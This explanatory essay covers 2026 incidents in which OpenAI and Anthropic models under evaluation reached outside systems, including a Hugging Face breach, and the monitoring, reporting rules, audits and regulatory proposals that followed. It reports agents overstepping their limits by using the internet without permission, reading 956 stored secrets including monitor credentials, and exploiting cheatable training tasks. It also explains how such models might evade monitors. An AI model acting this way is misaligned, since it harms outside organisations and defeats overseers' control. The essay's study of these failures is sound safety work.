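In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models undergoing security tests reached the computer systems of outside organisations. The responses to these incidents are unusually well documented because both companies later published accounts of their own mistakes.

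Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises a technical report that OpenAI released in August. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face came weeks after the alert, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

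The detector worked, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. How careless the decision was depends partly on how many similar false alarms the staff had seen. But the two teams held separate pieces of evidence that were stronger together. Suppose one alert in about a hundred is real, and a second, independent sign is 50 times as likely in a real incident as in a harmless one. The second sign raises the chance that the alert is real from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3, and few people would let a test continue at those odds.

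The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting their activity, so a monitoring tool needs accounts that cannot be reached from the systems it monitors.

OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another, from its own testing of an Anthropic model, on 4 August. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three transcripts contain an incident, for example, a company that samples one transcript in ten has only a 27 per cent chance of picking at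 least one of the three. One company's disclosure can therefore lead another to find incidents that its own monitoring missed, which is a good argument for disclosing incidents early.

Anthropic's human reviewers had also dismissed real warnings. Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for example because a model could score well by cheating, but reviewers sometimes wrongly marked these flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems to complete its task, while the company's public models did not behave as badly. OpenAI likewise found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. A company that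 repairs only the test environment may therefore leave part of the cause in its next model.

### Stopping by default

Since August, OpenAI has halted a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The evaluation on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required someone to establish that it was safe to continue.

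Stopping by default causes little disruption to a test, which can resume the next day, but a lot to a service that people rely on. Thirty minutes is also long enough to steal the message sorter's weights, which take 21 minutes to copy at 100 megabits per second.

Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught it and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The response was much faster and broader than before.

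On 18 November, OpenAI set out the requirements it now follows:

- It trains frontier models without a connection to the live internet.
- Its strongest models continually test the isolation, so that staff can find gaps before a model in training does.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs stop too.
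- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the live internet, the job pauses automatically and the security team gets an alert.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

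A connection of 100 megabits per second carries about 0.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, a small part of any large model. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Nobody did in June, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic pause therefore matters more, though it covers only the events that the monitor recognises. OpenAI concedes that it can't guarantee the isolation will hold against a more capable model.

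Anthropic's new monitor for its own security tests acts earlier. When it detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor flags an action, the model may learn to evade detection and keep the bad behaviour, so Anthropic built a modified version for training that is meant to prevent this.

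Anthropic paused external security testing of unreleased models until testers agreed to new practices. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers check this before every evaluation. They tell the model which systems are off limits, and a monitor ends any run that breaks the rules. These are fairly basic precautions, and Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

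### Whom to tell, and how soon

Commitment 9 of the European Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
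|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because the breach may still be going on and others can protect themselves if they hear of it quickly.

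Serious cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Under the Code, exfiltration occurs when an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accesses weights in secure storage or transfers them out of it. An intruder who opened the file without copying it would therefore have exfiltrated the weights. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The root cause analysis can follow. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks, sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps its records for at least five years. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less inclined to delay it.

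An event like the alert of 27 June, before any outside harm, would probably count as a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code asks developers to consider near misses in their risk assessments and to report patterns of near misses related to a serious incident. It does not require a separate report for each one, so regulators may learn of early warnings only after harm has occurred.

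California's SB 53 has a longer deadline and a much narrower definition. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other categories are:

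- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a foreign state stole the complete weights of a leading model and hurt nobody, the European Code would require the developer to report the theft within five days, but SB 53 probably would not require a report. This is a serious gap in SB 53, because by the time a stolen model injures someone, it may be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline.

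Companies can prepare for the Californian and European rules together, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only in cases where they might get around oversight. The coverage of internal models matters because an internal research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face incident.

The hospital's deadlines come mainly from the GDPR. If someone steals patients' messages, the firm must tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless harm to the patients is unlikely. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must also tell them directly, in plain language. A useful letter identifies the stolen messages and lists what the patient can do, such as watching for callers who know about a recent appointment.

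### Penetration tests and rewards for reported flaws

Developers can look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. In a penetration test, an organisation pays experts to try to break in. Both sides agree beforehand which systems the experts may attack, what they must not touch and whom to call if something breaks. Testing a copy of the message sorter with invented patients would avoid exposing real ones.

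As with attacks on a model, a failed attempt shows only what these testers could not do with the time and money they had. Under the European Code, developers should plan for non-state outsiders much like RAND's criminal syndicates, which are groups of about ten professionals working for several months. A week-long test by two consultants is weak evidence of whether the defences would hold against such a group.

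If the firm doesn't warn its security staff, the test also measures detection. The firm can record how long the testers worked before an alert appeared, and how long the staff then took to stop them. The hospital may learn more from these two times than from the number of flaws on the final list, since an attacker will eventually get in.

A reward programme, often called a bug bounty, pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw. It draws in people with more varied skills than one hired team, and the company pays only for results. The company needs to promise not to sue people who follow the rules, and it needs enough staff to read the reports. Staffing has become harder because AI tools have made it cheaper to search for flaws. Rewards work best for systems that the public can reach, since few companies would invite strangers to attack the servers that hold the weights.

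Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one team finds *n₁* flaws, another finds *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If one list has 20 flaws, the other has 15 and 5 are on both, the estimate is 60 flaws in total. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A developer should therefore treat 60 as a likely minimum.

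### What an auditor can conclude

An independent audit checks whether an organisation meets a standard or keeps its own promises. An auditor with internal access can read the settings, interview staff and check records. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every request for access to the weights. If the auditor picks 60 approvals at random and all are in order, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all approvals are faulty. But an administrator who went around the approval system would have left no approval to check, so the auditor should start from the log of actual access and look for the approval for each entry.

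An auditor without internal access can still show that a service leaks data or that a product's filters fail, and can also assess what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to grade the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies had published, covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The grades assess only these published commitments, so a company could score well without keeping them.

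Outsiders cannot count the copies of a developer's model weights or see how many people have access to them, which is partly why Anthropic disputed its rating in December 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the alert of 27 June until the company published it. Outside evidence can therefore reveal inadequate security, but it can rarely confirm that a developer's security is adequate.

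Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. Such reviews may soon be less voluntary. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it. The European Code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An audit firm that earned much of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that definition.

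### Proposals for compulsory standards and resident examiners

Several proposals in the autumn of 2026 would go beyond the duties already in force. One of them, OpenAI's October blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

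Others do not want the companies to write the rules. In a 16 September letter, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that Cantwell's plan also calls for mandatory standards, along with continuous independent testing.

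The most detailed case for examiners inside the companies is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that names no author. It has three parts. First, federal agencies would publish a hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the US government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Second, a team of federal examiners would work inside each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models. They would deal only with national security and have no say in content moderation or business decisions. Third, companies could be liable for harm caused by AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs.

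On 27 June, a resident examiner would have faced the same uncertain alert as OpenAI's staff, but with no evaluation to finish or release date to meet. That would help only if the examiner received the alerts and could order a stop, and the framework does not specify whether examiners would have that power.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of leading American developers is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Their eight measures are for the president, so not all of them need to wait for Congress. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, on the same site, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

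Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would check the models | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |
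| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's alert in June and its new requirements in November.

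### Capture, cost and secrets in one place

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. OpenAI's support for compulsory rules invites suspicion of this, since a company that already has a monitoring system and a team writing safety documents would find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would. This possible motive is a reason to have someone other than OpenAI write the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Resident examiners could be captured more gradually, because they work beside the same people every day and may hope for a job at the company. Rotating examiners between companies and making them wait before taking such jobs would reduce the risk.

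A regulator can also lose its independence to politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy makes a regulator's independence harder to judge. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined the administration's own system for testing models. At that time, the government had not published the framework behind the system, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

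The objection about cost is partly an objection to having many different rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of regulation costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants one federal law that overrides state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place, and none of the three bills would override them. Different reporting deadlines add little cost, because a company can work to the shortest. Conflicting technical requirements would cost much more, and on those Londono has the better argument, provided the single federal standard is not weak.

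Security work is also expensive. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, which a small developer could not do. A hazard scale would help by putting the heaviest duties on developers of the most dangerous models. The firm behind the message sorter might then need an annual penetration test and a working log, but no resident examiners.

The hardest objection to answer is that examiners would gather the most sensitive information from every leading developer. If a foreign intelligence service stole a government office's list of each company's unrepaired weaknesses, it could attack those companies much more easily. Governments have lost sensitive records before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The November framework calls for examiners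 to verify protection against theft, but it has no rules for protecting what they learn.

Examiners who work on site can avoid some of this danger by reading documents on the company's own machines and sending the regulator only a conclusion and the necessary evidence. However, each examiner is another person with access. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, so a team of 15 would be a large addition. But most of the team don't need that access, since they can check the access logs, watch a halt order take effect and question the staff who closed the last hundred alerts.
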